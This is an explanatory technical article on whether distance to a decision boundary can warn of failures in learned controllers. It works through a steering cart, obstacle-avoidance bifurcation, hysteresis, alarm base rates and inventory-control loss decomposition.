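# Distance to decision boundaries as a runtime warning signal for learned controllers

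## What distance to a decision boundary means for a learned controller

A learned controller steers a machine by a rule it acquired in training, from recorded data or by trial and error. Engineers choose the training method and the goal, but they don't write the rule. These controllers are usually neural networks, and they drive cars, move robot arms and play video games. In many of them, a very small change to certain inputs, such as sensor noise, produces a sharply different action. If a running system could measure how close it is to one of these inputs, it might be able to warn of trouble in time.

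Suppose a cart carries parcels down a corridor. Several times a second, it measures how far it is to the right of the center line and how far it is turned to the right. Its controller uses these two numbers to choose whether to steer left or right. The rule that maps each observation to an action is the controller's policy.

*Hysteresis-Based RL* (De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) uses two common policy designs on test problems that include a vehicle that must pass an obstacle on the left or right. In the first, a network estimates the total reward that will follow from each available action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. In the second, which suits a continuous range of actions, a network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve over that range, and the policy draws an action from the curve.

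### Where the action changes

When the list of actions is finite, a policy divides the possible inputs into regions, and every input in a region gets the same action. Pokou (2026), in *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, calls the whole pattern a tessellation. A decision boundary is the border between two regions, where the two highest-scoring actions tie. Image classifiers pick a label in the same way as such a controller picks an action, and for them Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between labels i and j as the set of inputs x with fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x), where f stands for a label's score. (A tie between two actions far down the ranking changes nothing. Only ties at the top count.)

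The boundary is harder to locate when a controller's outputs are continuous, as steering angles and motor torques are. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) fitted two kinds of network to simple functions with a sudden step. An ordinary network, which maps the input directly to an output, took every intermediate value between the training examples on either side of the step. A steering policy that did this would go straight ahead at some point between hard left and hard right, possibly the one action that nobody demonstrated. In an implicit policy, the network scores pairs of input and action, and a search then finds the best-scoring action. The result of that search can jump from one action to another, and the fitted function stayed sharp at the step. On a simulated task whose demonstrations switch abruptly from one goal to another, implicit policies kept a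 95% success rate in spaces of up to 16 dimensions, while ordinary policies did so only up to 8.

For an ordinary network with continuous outputs, a "boundary" has to mean a very steep slope. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K such that the action never changes by more than K times the change in the input. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) distinguishes a global constant, which holds everywhere, from a local one, which holds around a given input. A boundary is a place where the local constant exceeds a chosen high threshold. Some engineers cap the constant in training, mainly to stop humanoid robots from oscillating, according to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026). A low enough cap would remove steep slopes, but a single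 global cap can also exclude the best policy.

### Distance and score gap

Boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to a controller's input that alters its action. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines it for classifiers as the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ gets a different label from x. The bars denote a norm, a measure of size, and several norms are possible. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each component. The maximum norm, which the paper uses, is the largest change to any single component.

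One can also measure the distance inside the network. In a typical classifier, the earlier layers compute a list of numbers, called features, from the input, and the last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. The boundary between i and j is therefore flat in feature space, and the distance to it is exactly (fᵢ − fⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the lists of weights for the scores fᵢ and fⱼ.

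The score gap is the highest score minus the second highest. It takes almost no extra computation because the controller already computes the scores. Where the scores estimate future reward, the score gap estimates the action gap, which is the true difference in value between the best action and the second best. Some papers, such as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), instead measure the gap from the score of the correct class. That definition makes sense in training, but a running system doesn't know which class is correct.

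### The cart in numbers

Suppose the cart's controller is linear. Let x₁ be its offset to the right in decimetres and x₂ its heading to the right in degrees, and let the score for "left" minus the score for "right" be

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.

The cart steers left when this is positive and right when it is negative. (The −1 keeps it a little to the right of the middle.) In general notation the expression is w·x + b, with w = (3, 4) and b = −1, and the boundary is the line where it equals zero. The shortest way to that line runs at a right angle to it, and its length, by a standard formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) use in *DeepFool*, is

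|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Here ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5.

At one moment the cart is 0.5 decimetres to the right and points straight ahead, so x = (0.5, 0). The score difference is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. Moving the reading by (−0.06, −0.08), which is 6 millimetres and less than a tenth of a degree, brings it to the boundary. A little later the cart is 3 decimetres to the right and points 2 degrees to the right, so x = (3, 2). The score difference is 16 and the distance is 3.2. An error in the offset reading alone would have to be more than half a metre to change the command.

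Multiplying all three numbers in the rule by ten doesn't change the cart's behavior, because the sign of the expression stays the same. The score gap at the first input grows from 0.5 to 5, but the distance is still 0.1. If we instead divide the original numbers by a hundred, the weights become 0.03 and 0.04, and a score gap of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 10. Converting a gap to a distance therefore requires the slope, which is how quickly the gap changes as the input changes. A neural network's slope varies across inputs, so a small gap can leave plenty of room where the slope is shallow, and a large gap can vanish after a tiny change in the input where it is steep.

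The distance is also flawed because it depends on units. If the cart records its heading in tenths of a degree, the weight on the heading drops to 0.4, ‖w‖ drops to about 3.03, and the first input's distance rises to 0.17, though the cart itself hasn't changed. Someone has to decide how many degrees count as much as a decimetre. Dividing each reading by its typical sensor error is a reasonable choice, since the distance is then in multiples of that error.

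### Distance in a deep network

A deep network's decision boundaries are curved, and no formula gives the exact distance to them. *DeepFool* estimates the distance by repeating the linear calculation. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to that approximation's boundary, and starts again from there until the label changes. The result is an upper bound, because the search may have missed a shorter route. Certification methods give guaranteed lower bounds but need more computation.

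The score gap can substitute for the distance only if the two rise and fall together. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that for any classifier, if a change of input flips the label, the score gap was at most √2 times the length of the resulting change in the scores. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L, the distance is therefore at least the gap divided by √2·L. A large gap guarantees some distance from the boundary, provided L is known. The inequality gives no upper bound, so an input with a small gap may be near the boundary or far from it.

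Ngnawé and colleagues tested how well the score gap stands in for boundary distance in 32 image classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes. They ranked test images by score gap and by estimated boundary distance, then compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the classifiers, but only 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two, whose accuracy was not unusual and so would not have revealed the problem. The score gap is therefore a usable substitute for distance in some networks, but identifying them requires measuring the distance offline at least once.

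A more basic difficulty is that in many networks nearly every input is close to a boundary. Paiton and colleagues took 100 small photographs that their networks classified correctly, found the nearest boundary point for each, then the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, and in an ordinarily trained network the changes needed to reach a boundary became visible to the eye only beyond about the fiftieth direction. Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther away, and the training method affected the distance far more than the network's design or accuracy did. An alarm that fires whenever a boundary is near would therefore fire all the time on an ordinary image network. To be useful, it needs a network in which the distance varies between inputs for reasons connected with danger.

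### Alarms built on spread and on novelty

Boundary distance is an alternative to two older families of detector. One family, uncertainty detectors, gives a warning when the outputs of a model, or of several copies of it, vary widely. To build an ensemble, engineers train perhaps five networks on the same task from different random starting points, run all five on the current input, and use the spread of the outputs as the score. The score is low if the five steering angles are within a degree of each other and high if they range from left to right. Dropout sampling needs only one network. It computes the output many times, switching off a different random selection of the network's units each time, and again uses the spread as the score. If a policy already draws its actions at random, engineers can draw several for the same input and measure their spread directly. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal,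 Khamis and colleagues (2026) drew eight actions from a robot-arm policy at every decision point and averaged their standard deviations over the arm's six dimensions of movement.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. One type uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The autoencoder learns only from the training images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The detector's score is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Another type stores the controller's internal features for the training data and measures how far the current input's features are from these, for instance by the distance to the nearest few. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) would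 class feature-based detectors as out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors, which look for inputs on which this particular model errs, whether or not they resemble the training data.

Ensemble spread overlaps with boundary distance more than its definition suggests. Five networks trained separately will put the same boundary in slightly different places, so they give conflicting answers for inputs near it, and the spread rises. Reconstruction error has no such link to boundary distance, because the autoencoder never computes an action.

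### Setting and judging an alarm

Turning a detector's output into an alarm requires a threshold. An uncertainty or OOD alarm fires when the score rises above the threshold, and a boundary alarm fires when the distance falls below it. A common way to choose the threshold is to record scores on successful runs and pick a value that few of those runs would cross. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robots, does this with thresholds that vary over the course of a task, because scores may drift from phase to phase even in successful runs.

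Four measures describe the alarm. Recall is the share of failures in which it fires. Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by a failure. The false alarm rate is the share of safe moments, or safe runs, in which it fires. Lead time is how long before the failure it fires. Moving the threshold improves some of these measures and worsens others, sometimes drastically. In one set of simulated tasks in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a rule that readjusted the threshold after every run cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, but the monitor then flagged only 29% of the failing runs. When the rule readjusted the threshold only after successful runs, the false alarm rate was 8.2% and the monitor flagged 94% of the failing runs.

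To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold and report the area under the curve (AUROC). *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives the formula for robot monitors. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

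AUROC can overstate how well a monitor predicts failure. In the simulations of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failure was a timeout at step 220, so failing runs were also the longest, and a detector that only counted elapsed time reached an AUROC of 1.000. A monitor that counted the steps since the arm last moved appreciably scored 0.979 over whole runs, but 0.637 when given only an early part of each. Alarm thresholds also transfer poorly to new runs. The same team aimed for a 5% false alarm rate on validation data, but on new runs the rate was about 7% for the monitor that counted steps since the arm last moved and 26.5% for one that used the policy's internal features.

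### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Suppose a detector catches 90% of failing runs and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe ones. The numbers of correct and false alarms over 10,000 runs then depend on how common failure is.

| Failing runs | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 500 | 0.2% |

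The detector is the same in every row. With ten failures in 10,000 runs, for even half its alarms to be correct, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, more than fifty times lower than its current rate. The problem is worse when the rate applies to each moment instead of each run. A controller that acts ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 safe moments interrupts somebody about every 100 seconds.

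Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about network intrusion detection software. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a "low" rate has to be. It is easy to assume, wrongly, that an alarm from an accurate system means the event is probably happening, as *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) observes of engineers' monitoring tools.

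An alarm may not be worth acting on even when failures are common. For one of the robot policies in *RESCUE*, about 14% of runs failed, and the step-counting monitor caught 88% of those failures. By these figures, roughly two in three alarms were correct. Stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm was still worse than never intervening. On failing runs, the alarm came on average at step 133 of 220, when much of the time had already been used, and each false alarm ended a run that would have succeeded. The monitor would have broken even at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

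### The hypothesis and how it can fail

Distance to a decision boundary could plausibly warn of failures because noise near a boundary can make a controller alternate between two commands until the vehicle hits an obstacle that either command alone would have avoided. If many failures begin this way, the distance should shrink before they happen, and an alarm triggered by a small distance should catch them early enough, and with few enough false alarms, to be useful. This hypothesis can fail in three ways.

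A decision boundary may be harmless. At its first input, the parcel cart is 5 centimetres off the middle line, and either command will do for the next fraction of a second. Pokou proves more generally that, with two actions, the immediate loss from picking the wrong one equals the action gap, which is zero where the two actions tie. The proof applies to the boundaries of the best possible policy. A trained network's boundary may be somewhere else, where a wrong choice can cause a large loss.

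Distance to a boundary measures how easily a controller's answer would change, not whether the answer is correct, so a controller can fail far from any boundary. If the cart's offset sensor slips and reads a metre too far to the right, a cart in the middle of the corridor gets the input (10, 0). The distance to the boundary is 5.8, more than at either of the earlier inputs, but the cart steers firmly into the left-hand wall. Kalita and Singh found a similar problem in real classifiers of retinal scans, where many wrong labels stayed the same under blur, noise and slight rotation.

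The alarm may also come too late for the system to recover, and the deadline depends on how the system can respond. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored their simulated robot to saved moments of 66 failed runs and let it try again from there. When the policy simply continued, only 14 of the runs had any moment from which it had a reasonable chance of success, and in half of those the last such moment came by step 44 of 220. When the arm first performed a short scripted manoeuvre, in which it paused, sometimes let go of the object, and drew back, 33 of the runs had such a moment, and the median last moment was step 64.

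## Steering left or right around an obstacle: a boundary that causes crashes

An obstacle in the middle of a road leaves a vehicle two good options, left and right, with a bad one between them. The simulated vehicle of de Priester and colleagues is about the simplest version of this problem. It moves forward at a constant speed of 1, and its controller sets only the sideways speed u:

ẋ = 1, ẏ = u.

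Here x is the position along the track, from 0 to 3, and y is the offset from the center line, positive to the left. The controller chooses u from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An obstacle sits on the center line, and the target lies behind it at x = 3, y = 0. The rewards are the same on both sides, so neither way around is better.

The controller is a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the action with the highest estimated future reward. Roughly speaking, the trained policy steers left when y is positive and right when y is negative, so its decision boundary is the center line and the distance to that boundary is |y|. The team started the vehicle at y = 0.15, 0 and −0.15, with noise of magnitude 0.1 on the measurement of y. The vehicle passed the obstacle on the left from 0.15 and on the right from −0.15, but hit it from 0.

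### How noise holds the vehicle on the line

This crash takes a series of wrong readings. Suppose the vehicle is at y = 0.03, and the controller chooses a direction every 0.05 time units and always steers as hard as it can. An error of −0.1 makes the reading −0.07, so the controller steers right and the vehicle moves to y = −0.02. An error of +0.1 then makes the reading 0.08, so the controller steers left and the vehicle returns to y = 0.03. After these two steps, the vehicle has moved 0.1 forward with no net sideways movement. If the errors keep alternating like this, it drives straight into the obstacle. At y = 0.15, an error of 0.1 can't change the sign of the reading, so the vehicle keeps steering left and avoids the obstacle.

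The order of the errors matters as much as their size. Two later papers from the same group, *MultiHyRL* (de Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024) and *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (de Priester and Sanfelice, 2025), use an error that changes sign at every step, which the second paper compares to an adversary. Independent random errors are much less dangerous. If every value between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely, the average command at a small offset y is y/0.1, which points away from the line. The average offset then grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every 0.1 the vehicle travels, so a vehicle that starts at 0.01 typically travels about 0.23 before it leaves the range where noise can reverse its steering command. This delay causes a crash only if the obstacle is already close.

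A controller can also alternate between routes without sensor noise. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) compares a learned policy with a simple rule that, at every step, steers toward the passage closest to the goal. The candidate passages shift as the robot moves, so the rule's choice keeps changing. In one comparison, the rule's choice changed 55 times and the robot took 143 steps, while the learned policy's choice changed 10 times and the robot took 98 steps over a path of about the same length. In another, the robot following the rule turned back and forth until it hit an obstacle.

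De Priester and colleagues call the states where a controller can get stuck like this "critical points". A state is critical if, within some fixed small distance of it, there are two starting states whose paths stay in different halves of the track. In their example, these states lie around x = 0.4, y = 0. The definition depends on where the vehicle goes and not only on which command it gets, so a boundary between two commands that lead to the same place does not make a state critical.

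### Why a smooth policy drives straight ahead

The DQN policy can jump from one command to the other, but many steering controllers can't, because they use ordinary networks with continuous outputs, which map nearby inputs to nearby outputs. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove that such a policy can be unable to avoid the obstacle from some starting states, even with perfect sensor readings.

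Suppose the vehicle passes the obstacle on the left when it starts well to the left, and on the right when it starts well to the right. If the policy and the laws of motion are both continuous, the vehicle's later position is a continuous function of its starting point. As the starting point moves from left to right, the point where the vehicle draws level with the obstacle also moves from left to right without jumps, so for some starting point it must lie on the obstacle. Because the obstacle has width, a whole interval of starting points leads to a collision.

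The general proof uses a loop that encircles the obstacle, running along the left-hand path to the goal, across the goal area, back along the right-hand path, and across the starting area. If a continuous policy were safe from every start, following it from each point on the loop would move the whole loop into the goal area without touching the obstacle, and the loop could shrink to a point there. But no loop around an obstacle can shrink to a point without crossing it. A safe continuous policy therefore has to pass the obstacle on the same side from every start, which makes some paths longer than necessary. If the starts surround the obstacle, no continuous policy can reach the goal safely from all of them.

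The team developed an algorithm called multimodal policy optimization (MUPO) to produce a policy that jumps. Its network outputs several bell curves over the possible actions, such as one around "left" and one around "right", with a probability for each curve. The controller takes the action at the center of the most probable curve, so the action jumps when a different curve becomes the most probable. The algorithm also limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input, so that the jump comes from switching curves rather than from one curve sliding quickly from left to right.

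In simulation, the team started a car at +0.01, 0 and −0.01 metres from the middle of the road. MUPO's steering changed abruptly between these starts. The continuous policy of a standard algorithm changed its steering smoothly and went straight near the middle, which broke the safety limit. The same happened in a second task, where another vehicle approached from the side and the car had to speed up or give way. The team then tested both kinds of policy on a Geekplus M200 mobile robot driving at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the centre. With MUPO, the robot got past from every starting position they tried. The test shows that the failure occurs on real hardware, but not how often.

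During training, the continuous policy had looked about as good as MUPO, with similar rewards and no apparent safety violations. Zou and colleagues explain that the dangerous starts cover less than a centimetre, so random starts almost never land on them. If the dangerous interval were 1 centimetre wide on a road 3 metres wide, a random start would have a 1 in 300 chance of landing in it. A set of 100 random tests would miss it 72% of the time, and it would take about 900 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A deliberate search would find it in at most nine runs by beginning with one start that passes on the left and one that passes on the right, then repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half in which the side changes.

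*Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025), a paper on control methods that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, notes that the states where obstacle-avoiding controllers deadlock often form a set of zero size, but that arbitrarily small disturbances can give this set a positive size.

MUPO doesn't solve that problem because its controller has no memory. Close to the point where "left" and "right" are equally probable, noisy readings can make it alternate just as the DQN policy did. *A Safe Hybrid Control Framework for Car-like Robot with Guaranteed Global Path-Invariance* (2025) rejects memoryless switching because arbitrarily small noise can defeat it, even though it would work in theory. A controller therefore needs to be able to jump between left and right so that it doesn't drive straight ahead, and it needs some memory of its last choice so that it doesn't jump back.

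### Buridan's Principle

Zou and colleagues say they are the first to identify the mechanism behind policy bifurcation, but the underlying obstruction was known earlier. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, already treat it as well known in control theory. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described an example of it, a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, forty years before the MUPO paper.

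*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) starts from an old puzzle in which an ass standing exactly between two bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A(x) is the position, after some fixed time, of an ass that started at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If A is continuous, it also takes every value in between, so some starting positions leave the ass between the bales when the time runs out. This holds for any length of time, including one long enough for the ass to starve. Lamport's principle is that no mechanism can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the input varies continuously.

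The principle is hard to evade because the proof assumes nothing about how the ass decides. Lamport argues that the often-suggested rule "if you can't decide, stop" only adds another decision, because the driver now has to decide whether he can decide. Randomness doesn't help either, because a random vibration is as likely to keep a falling ball on a knife edge as to knock a balanced one off.

A driver who can stop can avoid a crash without choosing a side. Lamport's driver slows down continuously, depending on how close the car will come to the tree, and stops before he can hit it. He may then sit there undecided for a while. The vehicle in the DQN experiment has a fixed forward speed, so its controller can't stop it.

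The principle implies that a very long delay is possible, but not that it is likely. Computer engineers met the same problem in circuits that have to determine whether a signal arrived before or after a clock tick. With good design, the probability that such a circuit still hasn't settled falls exponentially with time, so engineers make failures negligible by allowing a little extra time. The vehicle with independent random errors behaves similarly, since its average offset grows exponentially, but the obstacle has to be far enough away to allow that time.

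### When a small distance is a correct alarm

Let w be the obstacle's half-width, with half the vehicle's own width added, and let d be the distance to the front of the obstacle. At full steering, the vehicle moves sideways as fast as it moves forward, so it can shift by at most d before it arrives. To pass on the side it is already on, it has to shift by w − |y|. To pass on the other side, it has to shift by w + |y|. The spare distance on the nearer side is

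s = d + |y| − w.

If s is negative, a collision is certain. While the vehicle steers fully away from the center line, |y| grows as fast as d shrinks, so s stays the same. While it drives straight, or alternates between left and right around the same offset, s shrinks by one unit for every unit travelled. So s is how far the vehicle can travel without keeping to one side and still get past the obstacle.

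In this example, w = 0.4, the front of the obstacle is at x = 1 and its back is at x = 1.5, and the noise is still 0.1. The vehicle is at y = 0.05 in every row of the table, so the boundary distance is the same throughout.

| x | d | s | Sides still open | An alarm at this moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.65 | both | correct, with time to act |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | both | correct, but urgent |
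| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 | left only | correct, with almost no time |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.15 | neither | too late |
| 2.5 | none | none | no obstacle ahead | false |

An alarm is therefore useful only when |y| is smaller than the noise, an obstacle is ahead, and s is larger than the distance the vehicle will cover before anything responds. If the response is to pick a side from one more noisy reading, it may pick the farther side, so the alarm has to come while d is still at least w + 0.1, which here means before x = 0.5.

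(Even when these conditions hold, the alarm means that a crash is possible, not that it is likely. With independent random errors, most vehicles at x = 0 would get past without help.)

The last row of the table shows a serious problem with a simple alarm that fires whenever |y| is below 0.1. The target lies on the center line, so every successful run ends with |y| close to zero and would set off the alarm. Behind the obstacle, the policy's command still changes at the center line, but it steers right from the left side and left from the right side, so both commands lead back to the line. A wrong reading pushes the vehicle slightly outward, but once it is more than 0.1 away, the noise is too small to put the reading on the wrong side. In front of the obstacle, by contrast, correct commands lead away from the center line and errors bring the vehicle back to it.

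De Priester and Sanfelice give a test for this difference. Their controller chooses between several ready-made policies, each with its own estimate of future reward. A state is critical if two policies tie for the highest estimate and following either one raises its own estimate and lowers the other's. Their example is a point on a line with targets at −1 and 1. The choice of policy changes at 0, where the policies push in opposite directions and noise can trap the point. It also changes near −1.6 and 1.6, but both policies push the same way there, and the point continues to its target. The test singles out 0, while a distance alarm would treat all three places alike. However, the test requires a reward estimate for each policy and a model of how the system moves.

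A large |y| does not guarantee safety either. If the vehicle detects the obstacle only at d = 0.1, with y = 0.2, then s is −0.1 and the vehicle will crash. A boundary alarm does not go off, because the offset is twice the noise.

### Hysteresis

A controller with hysteresis keeps its current choice until the input is well past the boundary. For example, a thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 doesn't switch back and forth around 20. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) uses two such thresholds in a partly learned flight controller and explains that the tracking error has to cross the gap between them before another switch can occur. Because the error changes at a limited rate, there is a minimum time between switches.

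Hysteresis-Based RL (HyRL), proposed by de Priester and colleagues, adds hysteresis to a trained policy. An automatic search finds the policy's critical points, which divide the track into a left and a right region. HyRL then extends each region across the dividing line by running the vehicle's motion backward in time from near the critical points, so the two regions overlap. It trains a new policy for each region, one that always passes on the left and one that always passes on the right. While the vehicle drives, the controller stores which policy is active and switches only when the measured position leaves that policy's region. De Priester and colleagues say the retraining is no more demanding than the original training because neither policy has to learn an abrupt change.

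They tested it from five starts, at y = 0, ±0.055 and ±0.15, with the same noise that had made the DQN policy crash. The vehicle cleared the obstacle every time. From ±0.055 it went left or right depending on which policy was active at the start, so the overlap is at least 0.11 wide. The team's rule requires the overlap to be wider than the noise magnitude, which was 0.1.

That rule looks too weak when errors can go in either direction. Suppose the regions end at −0.055 and 0.055, so that they overlap by 0.11. The readings in the earlier example, −0.07 and 0.08, would each cause a switch, and the vehicle would stay on the line as before. An overlap of twice the noise magnitude, here 0.2, prevents this. Hysteresis helped in the successful runs, but those runs don't prove the guarantee for an overlap of 0.11.

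*MultiHyRL* extends the method to scenes with eight and ten obstacles, which the controller receives as an overhead image. A standard continuous policy got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starts without noise and from many more with noise. The version with hysteresis reached the target from every start in every noise setting, though its path was usually slightly longer when there was no noise.

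Hysteresis has another drawback when an obstacle comes into view late. Suppose the switching points are at −0.1 and 0.1, and the vehicle is at y = 0.09 with "right" as its stored choice when it sees an obstacle 0.4 ahead. The vehicle crashes because passing on the right requires a shift of 0.49, although passing on the left would require only 0.31. To be safe, the controller has to pick a side while d is at least w plus the distance from the center line to a switching point, which is 0.5 in this example.

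HyRL also requires engineers to know roughly where the critical points are, but the timer-based method of de Priester and Sanfelice does not. After choosing a policy, their method predicts the system's motion and keeps that policy until another is predicted to be clearly better, or until a maximum time has passed. In a simulation with four targets on a plane, the system reached a target from every starting point they tried. With a fixed waiting time, it reached a target from most starting points but could get trapped between regions. The prediction requires computation and a model of the system, and a long maximum time can keep the controller on a poor policy.

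### Other ways to keep a choice stable

A planner can commit to a side before it works out the path. In *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026), the underlying method plans a path for every combination of left and right around the relevant obstacles, then picks the path that scores best. Three obstacles need eight plans and ten need 1,024, which is a good reason to train a network to propose the combination. But if the planner chooses afresh at each step, it could still alternate between two combinations with nearly equal scores.

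Some policies, like MUPO's, choose a type of behavior before they choose an action. Islam and Huber (2025) use this design in *Categorical Policies* to help simulated robots explore during training, and their policies learned faster than ones that draw actions from a single bell curve. Islam and Huber did not aim to improve safety, and a policy that chooses a behavior at each step can still switch behaviors from one step to the next.

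Averaging the two actions is a poor remedy here, because the equal-weight average of full left and full right is straight ahead, toward the obstacle. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) avoids rapid switching by averaging the actions of several expert policies, with weights that change gradually. Averaging works in that setting, where the experts that are hard to tell apart are suited to similar systems.

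Training can also keep a controller away from its boundaries. *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026) compares two ways of training a controller that switches heating equipment. The controller trained with the deterministic method operated close to its decision boundaries and switched far too often, even with a hundredfold larger switching penalty. The other method adds randomness to the controller's choices during training. A policy near a boundary then switches at random and incurs the penalty, so training favors larger margins. Both controllers achieved the same cost, so the extra switching only wore out the equipment. A heating controller may be able to avoid its boundaries altogether, but if vehicles can start anywhere across a road, some will start near the boundary between steering left and steering right.

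### Whether to warn or to repair

If engineers know about such a boundary, hysteresis is usually better than an alarm. It needs only one stored variable and acts at once, whereas an alarm needs a person or system to respond before s reaches zero. It also doesn't depend on how often the alarm would be false. On a physical robot, however, the benefit may be modest. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) reports that removing hysteresis from a learned controller increased the number of heading reversals, but the learned policy was still responsible for getting the robot to its goal.

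Boundary distance is still useful for finding the places where the controller needs repair. Engineers can search for critical points before deployment, as HyRL does. A running system can also record each moment when |y| is small and an obstacle is ahead. Those records could reveal critical points that the search missed, and a false entry does much less harm than a false emergency stop.

Lamport's argument bears on how the system should respond near boundaries that nobody has repaired. An alarm that triggers braking below a fixed distance has its own decision boundary, where noise can make the vehicle alternate between braking and driving on. A gradual response avoids this. If the vehicle's forward speed is proportional to its spare distance s, it slows down for as long as it remains undecided, and s shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero. In the idealized model, the vehicle may creep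 towards the obstacle for a long time, but it always keeps enough room to steer around it.

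## Inventory control and Atari games: why a close choice is often a cheap one

A shop that restocks every day also has decision boundaries. At one level of stock, ordering four boxes is worth as much as ordering eight, and with slightly more stock the smaller order becomes slightly better. A manager who picks the wrong order near this boundary loses almost nothing, but a vehicle that picks the wrong action just as close to a boundary may crash into an obstacle.

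### What a wrong action costs

Pokou works out this cost for a controller that collects a reward at every step. A reward k steps in the future counts only γᵏ as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. Let V*(s) be the value of the best action in s. In this notation, the action gap is

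Δ(s) = V*(s) − (value of the second-best action in s).

The indifference boundary between two actions is the set of states where they have the same value. If values change continuously with the state, the best policy's decision boundaries all lie on indifference boundaries.

Now take a policy π that sometimes errs. Its local loss in state s is

ℓ(s) = V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)),

which is the cost of this one choice if every later choice is perfect. The local loss is zero when π picks a best action. With only two actions, a wrong action can only be the second best, so it costs exactly Δ(s). With three or more, it costs at least Δ(s) and possibly far more. Suppose three orders are worth 50.0, 49.9 and 46.0. The gap is 0.1, but the worst order costs 4.0.

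A real policy doesn't become perfect after its first mistake, so the local losses have to be added up. Let V^π(s) be the expected total reward of following π all the way, and let S₁ be the next state. Taking the action π(s) earns the same immediate reward r whichever policy follows, so

Q*(s, π(s)) = r + γ E[V*(S₁)],

V^π(s) = r + γ E[V^π(S₁)].

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one and adding ℓ(s) to both sides gives

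V*(s) − V^π(s) = ℓ(s) + γ E[V*(S₁) − V^π(S₁)].

The bracket on the right is the quantity on the left, one step later. Expanding it again and again gives Pokou's policy-loss decomposition:

V*(s) − V^π(s) = E[ℓ(S₀) + γℓ(S₁) + γ²ℓ(S₂) + …].

The total loss from an imperfect policy is therefore the discounted sum of its local losses in the states it visits. With γ = 0.95, a mistake with a local loss of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total if the controller makes it once, and 2 if it makes it at every step.

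### Where the errors fell

Pokou tested several learning methods on problems small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. In the inventory problems, the state is the stock level and the current level of demand, and the controller orders 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 units. In the queue problems, the state is the queue length and the arrival rate, and the controller admits or rejects a new arrival. The two-action result applies exactly to the queue, but for the inventory the gap is only a lower limit on the loss from a mistake.

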